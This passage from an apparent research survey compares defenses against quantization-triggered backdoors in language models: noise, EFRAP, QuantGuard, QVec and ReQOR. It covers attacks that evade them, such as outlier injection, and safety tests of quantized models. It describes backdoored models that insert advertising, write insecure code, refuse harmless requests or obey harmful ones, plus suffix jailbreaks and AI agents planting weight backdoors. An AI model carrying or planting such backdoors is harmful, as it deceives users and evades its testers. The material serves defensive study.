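Range-based attacks need many weights to round the way the attacker planned. In the four-weight block (0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, with a scale of 0.1), suppose the repair has moved 0.31 to 0.26. The model behaves well with 0.26, but simple rounding always turns that weight into 0.30, close to its harmful value of 0.31. A user can break the attack by making some of the model's weights round the other way (to 0.20 in this example), without knowing what behavior the attacker planted.

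Gaussian noise, EFRAP, QuantGuard and QVec change how the weights are rounded, each in a different way. ReQOR leaves the rounding alone and corrects the quantized model's calculations. All five require the full-precision weights, so they can protect someone who quantizes a model, including a volunteer who converts models for others, but not someone who has only a quantized GGUF file.

### Gaussian noise

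The simplest defense is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. It needs no data and almost no computation. The numbers follow a bell curve, and the user chooses only their typical size, measured by the standard deviation.

Suppose many weights have the repaired value 0.26. Without noise, quantization rounds them all to 0.30. If the user first adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each weight, about 60% still round to 0.30, but the rest fall below 0.25 and round to 0.20. Their average is then 0.26, the value the attacker chose for good behavior. The individual weights are less accurate than before, but their errors no longer all push the model toward its harmful version. Bell-curve noise of a similar size has nearly the same effect.

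The right amount of noise differs between models. In the 2025 experiments on GGUF k-quants, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the code security of an attacked Qwen2.5-3B to its original level without much loss of ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage. Part of the reason may be that the range within which a weight can change without altering its stored value is narrower in Llama. Under LLM.int8(), the average width of this range is 0.00035 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.00068 in Qwen2.5-3B. But a twofold difference in width doesn't fully explain a tenfold difference in noise, and the experiments gave no rule for predicting the right amount.

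The number of bits matters too. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, adapted the 2024 attack of Egashira and colleagues to image classifiers and tried several amounts of noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Standard deviation of noise | ASR, 8 bits | Accuracy, 8 bits | ASR, 4 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 97.5% | 94.3% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
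| 0.0001 | 7.9% | 94.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 0.001 | 6.8% | 94.0% | 31.4% | 93.4% |
| 0.01 | 43.1% | 89.5% | 67.7% | 88.4% |

Noise of 0.0001 is enough to suppress the backdoor at 8 bits but has almost no effect at 4 bits, where the rounding steps are about 18 times wider. The largest amount of noise partly restores the backdoor, as Ma and colleagues had also found. Against Hong and colleagues' attack on the same network at 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed above 96% at every noise level.

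A user who doesn't know the attack could add as much noise as possible without lowering the model's test scores. This would have worked for the classifier in the table but failed for an attacked Gemma-2-2b that Seo and colleagues tested. Noise of 0.001 lowered that model's MMLU score by 2.7 points, so a cautious user would have chosen 0.0001. With that amount, the model still complied with 43% of harmful requests after the contrastive attack.

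Even a well-chosen amount of noise can reduce a model's general performance. When Yang and colleagues added noise of 0.001 to an attacked Gemma-2B before NF4 quantization, the quantized model mentioned the brand in 0.07% of answers instead of 89.3%, but its MMLU score fell from 38.9% to 30.7%.

### EFRAP, the earlier defense for image classifiers

Noise changes the rounding of weights at random, whether or not they matter to the backdoor. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed deliberately choosing which weights to round differently. They reasoned that a weight with a large rounding error gives the attacker more room to hide a backdoor than a weight with a small one. To test this, they took a ResNet-18 that carried the backdoor of Ma and colleagues and reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero.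 Reversing the rounding of the weights with the smallest errors worked less well.

Reversing the rounding of a weight also adds the least error when its original rounding error is large. Rounding 0.26 to 0.20 instead of 0.30 increases the error from 0.04 to 0.06, while rounding 0.301 to 0.40 instead of 0.30 increases it from 0.001 to 0.099.

At 4 bits, however, simply reversing the largest errors could badly damage accuracy. EFRAP therefore decides weight by weight, using a small set of ordinary images. For each weight, it trains a number *c* between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up) to minimize

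Σ *E* · *D*(*c*, *r*) + (*Wx* − *Q*(*W*)*x*)² + Σ [1 − 4(*c* − ½)²]

*E* is the weight's normal rounding error, *r* is the opposite of the normal rounding choice, and *D* is the cross-entropy between *c* and *r*.

- The first term favors reversing each weight, most strongly where the error is large.
- The second keeps the layer's output on ordinary images close to the full-precision output. *W* is the layer's original weights, *Q*(*W*) its quantized weights and *x* its input.
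- The third pushes each *c* toward 0 or 1, because a weight can't round partly up.

The second term comes from a standard approximation. If quantization changes the weights by Δ*W*, the model's loss changes by about Δ*W* · *g* + ½ Δ*W* · *H* · Δ*W*ᵀ, where *g* and *H* contain the first and second derivatives of the loss. In a fully trained model, *g* is close to zero, which leaves the part containing *H*. Approximating *H* one layer at a time turns that part into the squared change in each layer's output, which a user can measure without labeled images.

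The user needs unlabeled clean images equal to 1% of the dataset and must replace the quantizer's rounding step. Processing a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet took about seven minutes on one consumer GPU.

Li and colleagues tested EFRAP against the attacks of Tian, Hong, Ma and their colleagues, at 8 and 4 bits, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In all 12 cases, EFRAP cut the attack success rate from above 96% to below 4.3%, and accuracy was 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points higher than without the defense. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the backdoor had been using up some of the quantized model's limited capacity. Another likely reason is that EFRAP also optimizes the rounding for accuracy, which matters most at 4 bits, where the largest gains occurred.

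Both main terms are necessary. At 4 bits, the first term alone cut the ASR of Ma and colleagues' attack to 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to 51.5%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 84.4% and lowered the ASR further. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less reliable. With 5% of the data, this time with labels, it nearly eliminated Tian's and Hong's backdoors on CIFAR-10 but left the ASR of Ma and colleagues' attack at about 99%.

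An attacker who knew about EFRAP did not defeat it. Li and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate even when the user reverses the rounding of every weight. The backdoor worked 98.6% of the time when the rounding of every weight was reversed, but only 1.7% of the time under EFRAP, which reverses only some. A better-informed attacker could simulate EFRAP itself during training, which would be a harder test.

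Yang and colleagues had less success with EFRAP. It reduced the attack success rate to below 3% in most cases but left it at 47.5% for Hong and colleagues' attack on an 8-bit VGG13 and at 38.6% for the adapted 2024 attack on a 4-bit MobileNetV2.

EFRAP is also a poor fit for language models. Seo and colleagues point out that an image classifier processes each input once, while a language model generates one token after another. Small differences in its internal values can therefore accumulate over a long answer.

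### QuantGuard, which prepares the weights before quantization

QuantGuard applies a similar idea to language models. Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, also train a variable that controls how each weight rounds, and favor reversing the rounding of weights with large errors. They add constraints that keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones and the weights close to their released values.

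EFRAP replaces the quantizer's rounding step, but QuantGuard adjusts the weights before quantization, so users can keep the quantization software they already have. For example, lowering a weight from 0.26 to 0.249 would be enough to make it round to 0.20. QuantGuard requires a small set of calibration text and enough computing power for gradient-based training.

Zheng and colleagues tested QuantGuard on six language models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, in 8-bit, FP4 and NF4 formats. The attacked models wrote insecure code, produced advertising, or refused harmless requests. The defense reduced these behaviors to about the level of clean models and largely preserved the models' general ability. The paper's abstract does not mention a test against an attacker who knows about the defense.

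The tests by Seo and colleagues mostly agree. They ran QuantGuard with 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca on 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior, and averaged each result over the three formats. The ASR was below 4% in 35 combinations. The exception was Gemma-2-2b with the contrastive attack on its safety training, where the quantized model still complied with 63% of harmful requests. Seo and colleagues do not explain why. QVec and noise of 0.001 each reduced the same model's rate to zero, so this backdoor was not unusually hard to remove.

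### QVec, which subtracts the change that quantization makes

Yang and colleagues base their defense, QVec, on task arithmetic. In task arithmetic, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights is called a task vector, and subtracting it from the model tends to remove the skill that the fine-tuning taught. Yang and colleagues argue that if quantizing a model makes it harmful, the change in its weights is a task vector for harm, and the user should subtract some of it.

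The method has three steps:

1. The user quantizes the model and computes the change in each weight, δ = *Q*(*W*) − *W*.
2. The user moves the full-precision weights a little in the opposite direction, to *W* − αδ.
3. The user quantizes the result.

The weight 0.26 rounds to 0.30, so δ is 0.04. With α = 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.26 − 0.012 = 0.248, which rounds to 0.20.

Under simple rounding, QVec does much the same thing as EFRAP's preliminary experiment. The correction multiplies each weight's distance from its nearest allowed value by 1 + α. A weight rounds the other way if this new distance exceeds half a step, which happens when its original rounding error was larger than 1/(2(1 + α)) of a step. With α = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.38 of a step. If the errors are spread evenly, the method reverses the rounding of the 23% of weights with the largest errors and raises the average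 squared rounding error by about a third. Unlike EFRAP, QVec has no second term to protect accuracy.

Yang and colleagues present two kinds of evidence that the change is specifically harmful. Quantization consistently made harmful answers more likely across prompts in attacked models, but had little effect on their likelihood in clean models. They also shuffled the values of δ within each layer, which kept the size of the correction but changed its direction. The original δ worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4, while the shuffled δ needed about 0.8. The direction therefore matters, although a large enough shuffled correction also weakened the backdoor.

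To choose α, Yang and colleagues try several values and keep those that preserve at least 95% or 98% of the model's accuracy, both before and after quantization. Their algorithm then picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. This conflicts with their threat model, in which the user knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal and so could not measure that rate. If no value preserves enough accuracy, the algorithm sets α to zero, which leaves the backdoor in place. This happened with a 4-bit ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet at the 98% setting.

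With α chosen this way, the results were good. On CIFAR-10, QVec cut the ASR of Hong and colleagues' attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 98.2% to 0.1%, and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. It did less well on a 4-bit MobileNetV2, where between 9% and 18% of attacks still succeeded. On language models, all of them carrying versions of the 2024 attack, the results were:

| Model and behavior | Format | Attacked | With noise of 0.001 | With QVec |
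| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, brand name | LLM.int8() | 92.9% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Gemma-2B, brand name | FP4 | 80.4% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Gemma-2B, brand name | NF4 | 89.3% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Gemma-2B, refusals | LLM.int8() | 25.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-2B, refusals | FP4 | 60.7% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2B, refusals | NF4 | 39.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| StarCoder-1b, secure code | LLM.int8() | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
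| StarCoder-1b, secure code | FP4 | 3.4% | 66.9% | 90.0% |
| StarCoder-1b, secure code | NF4 | 4.7% | 63.9% | 88.8% |

For advertising and refusals, noise did about as well as QVec. For code, QVec made the quantized models write secure code more often than the attacked models did at full precision (49.0% to 79.7%). This fits the rounding example, where the harmful value was 0.31 and the repaired value was 0.26. A weight that rounds to 0.20 is further from the harmful value than the repaired weight was.

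That overshoot probably also explains why QVec reduces the model's general performance. Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3, since a real user could not tune it against the attack. At that setting, QVec removed the backdoors very well but lowered MMLU scores by 4.9 to 11.4 points compared with the undefended quantized models.

Yang and colleagues state that their defense does not cover tampered quantizers such as QuRA and LLMQuA. They also tested an attacker who knows about QVec and plants very large weights. The results were mostly favorable, and the last part of this section examines them.

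### ReQOR, which repairs the quantized model's calculations

ReQOR, by Seo and colleagues, does not try to change how the weights round. It finds out where the quantized model's calculations differ most from the full-precision model's and adds back what is missing. The user needs the full-precision model, its quantized version and 50 ordinary prompts, and no training is necessary. The steps are:

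1. The user runs the quantized model on the prompts, lets it write up to 16 tokens for each, and records the input to every weight matrix.
2. For each recorded input, the user computes the matrix's output with the full-precision weights and with the quantized weights, and takes the difference.
3. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the patterns across the matrix's outputs that account for most of these differences.
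4. The user attaches a small adapter to each matrix, which restores the full-precision result along the strongest patterns.

If *F*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the outputs of one full-precision matrix and its quantized version, and the columns of *B* are the chosen patterns, the corrected output is

*Q*(*x*) + (*F*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)) · *B* · *B*ᵀ

The adapter has the same form as a LoRA adapter, but the user calculates it directly from the two sets of weights. The user does not need the full-precision model afterward.

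Step 2 gives both versions the same input because a direct comparison of the two models at layer 20 would include differences accumulated over the previous 19 layers. The inputs should also come from the quantized model, since those are the ones it will receive in use. With one pattern per matrix, recording inputs from the quantized model as it generated text removed the backdoor completely in nine test cases. Recording them from the full-precision model left the backdoor with a success rate of up to 12.7%.

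Ordinary prompts are enough to repair a model that complies with harmful requests because the prompts only determine which output patterns the adapter restores. Along those patterns, the corrected matrix matches the full-precision one for any input, including requests the user never tried.

The choice of patterns matters more than their number. Seo and colleagues compared four choices on three attacked models:

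| Attacked model | No defense | 32 strongest patterns | 32 random patterns | 32 weakest patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, advertising | 76.4% | 0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal | 17.8% | 0% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-2-2b, harmful requests | 88.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

In these three models, repairing only the strongest pattern in each matrix reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When that pattern was taken from the raw difference in weights, without considering the inputs, the success rate still averaged 30%. The differences were also larger in the attacked models than in clean models, and concentrated in fewer patterns. The range-based attacks apparently work through a small part of each matrix's output, which makes the models easy to repair once the user knows which part.

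The adapter takes up memory. Averaged over the four models and three formats in the main tests, the quantized models occupied 2.81 GiB. Restoring 32 patterns per matrix raised this to 2.90 GiB, and restoring every observed pattern raised it to 4.90 GiB. The full-precision models took 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. Someone with room for the complete repair could therefore run the released model at 16 bits, where these backdoors stay dormant. Using fewer prompts shrinks the complete repair, and on one model as few as ten prompts still kept the ASR below 1%. Even so, the version with 32 patterns is more useful for most users.

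Seo and colleagues prove that QERA and EoRA, two existing tools for improving the accuracy of quantized models, give the same correction as ReQOR under ideal conditions. In one comparison with a single pattern, the exact version of QERA matched ReQOR at 0%, EoRA left 8%, and a faster approximation of QERA left 43%. A user who applied the right accuracy tool, with inputs from the quantized model, might remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

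### The defenses compared

Seo and colleagues tested four of the five defenses on the same models, attacked with the 2024 attack, Q-Misalign or the contrastive attack. They tested each attack with three behaviors and three simple-rounding formats. The table shows averages over their 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior. The EFRAP figures come from the EFRAP paper's 12 tests on image classifiers and are not directly comparable.

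| Defense | What the user needs besides the full-precision weights | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Change in MMLU, in points | ASR, outlier injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 53.4% | 100% | – | 68.2% |
| Noise of 0.001 | The right amount of noise | 1.0% | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| EFRAP (images) | 1% of the data, unlabeled; a modified quantizer | 1.8% | 4.3% | Image accuracy: +0.6 to +10.7 | Not tested |
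| QuantGuard | 1,000 ordinary samples; training | 2.3% | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | The right α | 0.9% | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| ReQOR, 32 patterns | 50 ordinary prompts; 3% more memory | 1.7% | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all patterns | 50 ordinary prompts; 74% more memory | 0.9% | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

The attacked models' average ASR at full precision was 1.4%, so every defense brought the quantized models close to the behavior of the released ones. Against range-based attacks, well-chosen noise removes the backdoor about as well as any other defense, but ReQOR needs no tuning against the attack and recovers some of the ability the model lost in quantization.

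The team that built ReQOR produced these results and ran the other methods at fixed settings. The models in the main tests had at most 3 billion weights, and the formats all used simple rounding. Of these defenses, only adding noise has published results against the k-quant attack.

### Attacks that do not depend on narrow ranges

Noise, EFRAP, QuantGuard and QVec rely on the harmful behavior disappearing when some weights round differently. The outlier injection of *Widening the Gap* and the simulated transformations of Zhan and colleagues do not depend on exact rounding. Only the first of these attacks has been through a direct test with some of the defenses:

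| Defense | Outlier injection | Training with simulated noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Mostly failed (tested) | Should fail and might activate the backdoor (inference) |
| EFRAP | Should fail (inference) | Should fail (inference) |
| QuantGuard | Failed (tested) | Should fail (inference) |
| QVec | Failed in one test, worked on a different outlier attack in another | Should fail (inference) |
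| ReQOR | Worked (tested) | Should help, but 32 patterns may not be enough (inference) |

In the earlier example of outlier injection, an outlier of 7.0 widened the step to 1.0, so the weight 0.31 rounded to 0. QVec with α = 0.3 would raise that weight to 0.403, which still rounds to 0. Only an α above 0.61 would change the result, and the weight would then round to 1.0, more than three times its original value. For the weight −0.12, α would have to exceed 3.

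EFRAP has the same problem, because it can only choose between 0 and 1.0. The second term of its objective might round a few of the zeroed weights up to preserve the layer's total output. But GPTQ also adjusts its rounding to preserve that output, and *Widening the Gap* reports success against GPTQ. QuantGuard, the tested defense most similar to EFRAP, failed too, which also suggests that EFRAP would fail.

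The conflicting result for QVec comes from the test with an attacker who knows about the defense. Yang and colleagues trained models to contain weights of about 10 to stretch the scale. On an 8-bit Gemma-2B, QVec cut the advertising rate from 89.7% to 0.3%. On image classifiers, it cut the ASR from 91.9% to 8.0% in one case but only from 50.1% to 20.3% in another. However, the attack had already ruined the classifiers' accuracy.

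This attacker was weaker than the one in *Widening the Gap*. On Gemma-2B, the attack kept the range-based repair and added large weights, so the hidden behavior could still depend on exact rounding. Yang and colleagues also calculate the stretched step as 10/7, or 1.43, but that is the formula for 4 bits. At 8 bits, the step would be 10/127, or about 0.08, so far fewer weights would round to zero. The 65.6% that Seo and colleagues measured on models with the published attack is the better guide.

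ReQOR succeeds because the repair doesn't depend on why a contribution disappeared. The two versions differ by what the zeroed weights would have added to the output, and ReQOR restores any of this that belongs to one of the chosen patterns. The complete repair left an ASR of 0.3% and the smaller repair left 6.9%, so this attack may affect more patterns than the range-based attacks do.

None of the papers on these defenses tested them against the attack by Zhan and colleagues, which is newer than most of the papers. That attack trains the model to misbehave under random noise, so adding noise before quantizing might activate the backdoor. Noise did activate the backdoor in FAB, the fine-tuning attack that also trains with noise.

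Changing the direction of rounding should not help either. The simulated noise has no preferred direction, so a model that misbehaves when 0.26 becomes 0.30 should also misbehave when it becomes 0.20. QVec would make the disturbance slightly larger. GPTQ provides some indirect evidence that changing the direction does not help. It already rounds many weights away from the nearest value, but it still activated the advertising version of Llama-3.1-8B with three of the four calibration texts. With the fourth, the behavior stayed mostly dormant, so some choices of rounding do suppress it, but nobody has shown how to find them without knowing the attack.

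ReQOR has a better chance of working because it makes the disturbance smaller. The same Llama model hardly misbehaved after 8-bit GPTQ, which suggests that the behavior stays dormant if the quantized model remains close enough to the released one. But the noise-trained attack does not depend on particular rounding errors, so the differences may be spread over many patterns, as they are in clean models, and restoring 32 patterns might not bring the model close enough.

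An attacker could also target ReQOR by making the differences small on ordinary prompts and large on the inputs the attacker cares about. Seo and colleagues did not test this attack, which they name as future work. Their attacks on language models had no input trigger. A backdoor that needs a trigger phrase as well as quantization, as in AgentQ, might use patterns that testing with 50 ordinary prompts would miss.

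ReQOR also treats the released model's behavior as correct, so it would restore an ordinary backdoor that already works at full precision. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) similarly notes that earlier defenses against quantization-conditioned backdoors are hard to extend to ordinary ones.

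## Testing the model that will run instead of the model that was released

Safety test results for a released model apply to the deployed model only if every step between release and deployment preserves the behavior that was tested. Transformation-triggered backdoors are designed to change that behavior, but ordinary compression can change it too.

### Safety changes that nobody planned

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared an untampered Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with three quantized versions. Another language model judged the answers to 300 prompts per test:

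| Test | 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Succeeded on ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Complied with deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

At INT4, the model followed explicit instructions about as well as before but complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often. With 300 prompts, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 raised compliance with unsafe requests from 57% to 78%. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 3% to 42%, so some of that compliance was probably useless text.

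Tests of answer quality can miss such changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or fell by less than 2 points. In the worst case, GPTQ raised the quality score of Llama-3.2-1B by 8.5 points and lowered its refusal rate by 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, and none used a k-quant of 4 bits or more. But AWQ made Agnihotri and colleagues' Qwen model refuse slightly more often, so a result for one model and format is weak evidence about another.

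Agnihotri and colleagues also looked for a suffix, a string of text added to a request, that would make the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B comply while the 16-bit version still refused. They optimized one suffix on 24 unsafe requests and tried it on 426 others:

| Version | Complied without suffix | Complied with suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| INT4 | 44.1% | 46.2% |

The suffix widened the gap between the versions from 8 to 14 points, mostly by making the 16-bit model more cautious. A cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases put the INT4 model's compliance at 80%, because many answers started by agreeing but contained nothing harmful. The effect on harmful content was small, although the paper describes this as a jailbreak of the quantized model.

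Searching separately for each request works much better. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a testing tool that looks for a suffix that makes a model refuse a request at one precision and comply at another. It succeeded for 84% of requests on average when the two versions used different 16-bit formats, and for 99.5% when they used 16-bit and 8-bit integers. An attacker with access to the deployed model could search for a suffix against that model alone, so the disagreement matters most to testers, who may rule out a jailbreak that works on the deployed model if they try it only on the released one.

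### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Quantization can also undo unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with unlearning methods that protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

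Quantization can accidentally undo unlearning through the same rounding that attackers use to undo the repair phase of a quantization attack. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.31 to 0.27 in a block with a scale of 0.1, both values round to 0.30, and quantization erases the change.

In one experiment, the original model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 for similarity to the real text. Unlearning cut the score to 13.0, about what a model never trained on the novels would get. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits had little effect, because finer steps preserve more of the small changes made by unlearning. On a collection of news articles, GPTQ and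 AWQ restored about as much of the unlearned material as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With the same unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on that knowledge from 75.6 to 16.4, but also reduced its score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. Newer methods, including those in *KUDA* (2026), *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), also limit how much unwanted knowledge returns at 4 bits. A developer who relies on unlearning for safety can reduce the problem, but has to check the quantized model to know whether the unlearning worked.

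### Backdoor detectors on quantized models

Testing the deployed model is harder if the testing tools stop working on it. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) put ordinary backdoors into two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, and ran five detectors at each precision:

- Neural Cleanse, which several earlier studies also used, looks for unusually small triggers.
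- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for unusual patterns in the model's internal values.
- STRIP checks whether an answer stays the same when the image is blended with others.
- Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that ordinary images rarely activate.

At full precision, the detectors flagged a backdoor in two of ten tests. At 8 bits, they flagged one in none of the tests, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, they flagged one in a single test.

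The drop from 20% to zero comes from a single detector, because only Neural Cleanse had found anything. At 8 bits, its search returned a patch of the same size for every class. Pandey and Ye think that the quantized weights gave the search too little information about which way to adjust the patch. If so, Neural Cleanse failed more because it is hard to run on 8-bit software than because the backdoor changed.

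Their 4-bit test suggests the same thing. They rounded the weights but calculated in 32 bits, and Neural Cleanse still caught the traffic-sign backdoor. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, so nobody would have deployed it. A user could try the same approach with an 8-bit model by multiplying the stored integers by their scales and running the detector on the restored weights.

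Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization, which makes sense for an ordinary backdoor because it is already active. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is still dormant at that point, and Tian and colleagues' detectors did much better after compression than before it. A user who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect should run detectors on both the original and the quantized model.

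Quantization also does not reliably remove ordinary backdoors. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edit the weights of models that answer questions about images so that a faint pattern in an image made the model give the attacker's answer. The researchers then quantized six of the edited models to 4 and 8 bits and tested each version on 50 samples. In three of the 12 quantized versions, the backdoor still worked at least 96% of the time.

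In most of the other cases, quantization disabled the backdoor but also ruined the model. At 8 bits, for example, the edited versions of QwenGuard, an image moderation model, gave malformed answers to nearly all ordinary images. The unedited models still worked at both precisions, so the edits had made the models fragile. At 4 bits, however, the QwenGuard that Opus had edited lost its backdoor and still agreed with the unedited model on 98% of ordinary images. This result, from the paper's own figures, is an exception to its conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness.

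In a more encouraging test from the same paper, an AI agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. Those backdoors changed less than 0.03% of the weights and left visible outliers. A range-based quantization attack spreads tiny changes over many weights, so the agent might miss it.

### Comparing the released and deployed models side by side

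The most direct check is to send the same requests to the released and deployed models and compare the answers. The tester doesn't need to know what the attacker planted, because a brand name that appears in only one set of answers stands out.

Overall scores are not enough for this comparison, because two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but share only 60 correct answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the overlap between the original and quantized models' correct answers. Some disagreement is normal after rounding. With enough searching, PrecisionDiff found disagreements for most requests even in untampered models. Finding one is not evidence of an attack, so the tester also needs a baseline, ideally a trusted model of the same family quantized in the same way.

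Random testing works well for frequent behaviors and badly for rare ones. If a behavior appears on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of inputs that show the behavior | Number of tests | Chance of missing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 | 1% |
| 1% | 300 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% |
| One in a million | 300 | 99.97% |

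To keep the chance of missing a backdoor at 5%, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests. Many of the language-model attacks that need no input trigger affected at least a fifth of the relevant answers, so even a short test would probably have exposed them. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is at least as hard to detect as the case in the last row, because the phrase may never occur in ordinary text.

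The formula also assumes that the tester sends the right kind of request and recognizes the behavior. History questions wouldn't reveal that a model writes insecure code, and a tester who saw the code might not notice the flaw. Comparing the released and converted models doesn't expose an ordinary backdoor, because both versions misbehave in the same way.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with a hidden tool call triggered by a date, recommends evaluations that try to provoke a model instead of only measuring it. Testers would vary the context, the available tools and the randomness of the answers, and test more heavily wherever the behavior starts to change. For agents, they would also judge what the model does, not just what it says. This makes testers more likely to find a trigger that is a date or a topic, but they still have no realistic chance of guessing an arbitrary phrase.

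The number of versions is another obstacle. Suppose a publisher wants to cover nine k-quants, three simple-rounding formats, and AWQ and GPTQ with four calibration texts each. That makes 20 versions, or 60 combinations to test if each version runs on three types of machine. Ignoring differences in calibration text would be risky, since the choice of text alone can decide whether an attack works under GPTQ. Someone who runs one version on one machine has a much easier job because they can test that exact combination, including the system prompt and tools.

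Publishers with many quantized versions of a model can test the riskiest first. Kadadekar built a quick screen that measures how much quantization changes the wording of a model's refusals. It rated 23 of 45 quantized versions low-risk and flagged for full safety testing all ten that had lost refusals but kept most of their quality. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 versions, and it measures only refusals, so it would not catch a model that inserts advertisements.

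### Hashes, exact rebuilds and publisher-made files

A test result is useful only if the tested model is the one that runs. If a downloaded file has the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) as the tested file, the two files are almost certainly identical. But a match doesn't show that the file is harmless, and it doesn't verify the software or the chip that runs the model. In the Weight2Shell demonstration, the weight files on the two machines had matching hashes.

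Exact rebuilds can expose a dishonest converter, and Linux distributions already use them for ordinary software. In continuous tests of Debian, over 96% of packages are identical when rebuilt. For quantized models, the main obstacle is missing build details. Liu and Tsai found that the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of their 198 GGUF repositories, but only 19 descriptions named the version of llama.cpp used to make the files.

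Small omissions in what an uploader publishes can stop others from rebuilding a quantized model exactly. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild any of the 23 quantized versions of one Qwen model from the named formats alone. They rebuilt all 23 exactly after copying the number format of each weight matrix from the published files. They could not recreate the importance matrix, even with the same calibration text and software version. Their own matrix was very close to the published one, but using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (its separate blocks of numbers). An uploader therefore has to publish the matrix itself, not just the calibration text.

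Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into the file. Independent parties would then repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Checking only a random sample of the file would take less work, but it has the same statistical weakness as random test prompts and would usually miss a tiny edit. The list would also have to include any defense that changes the rounding. Otherwise, a file protected with EFRAP or QuantGuard would not match a standard rebuild and would look tampered with.

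An exact rebuild does not show that the original weights are harmless or that the file works. In October 2026, two months after the first tests, Ollama's library was still distributing the five broken files that Patodiya had rebuilt exactly.

Quantized files from the original developer remove the outside converter from the chain. They can also perform better. Four low-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed in Ollama's library. Qwen published its own files at only two of those levels, and they solved 102 and 125 of the 164 programming tasks. The developer is in a good position to test every version it offers, but its name on a file is not evidence that it did. An official file offers no protection if the developer is the attacker.

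### What registries and official guidance cover

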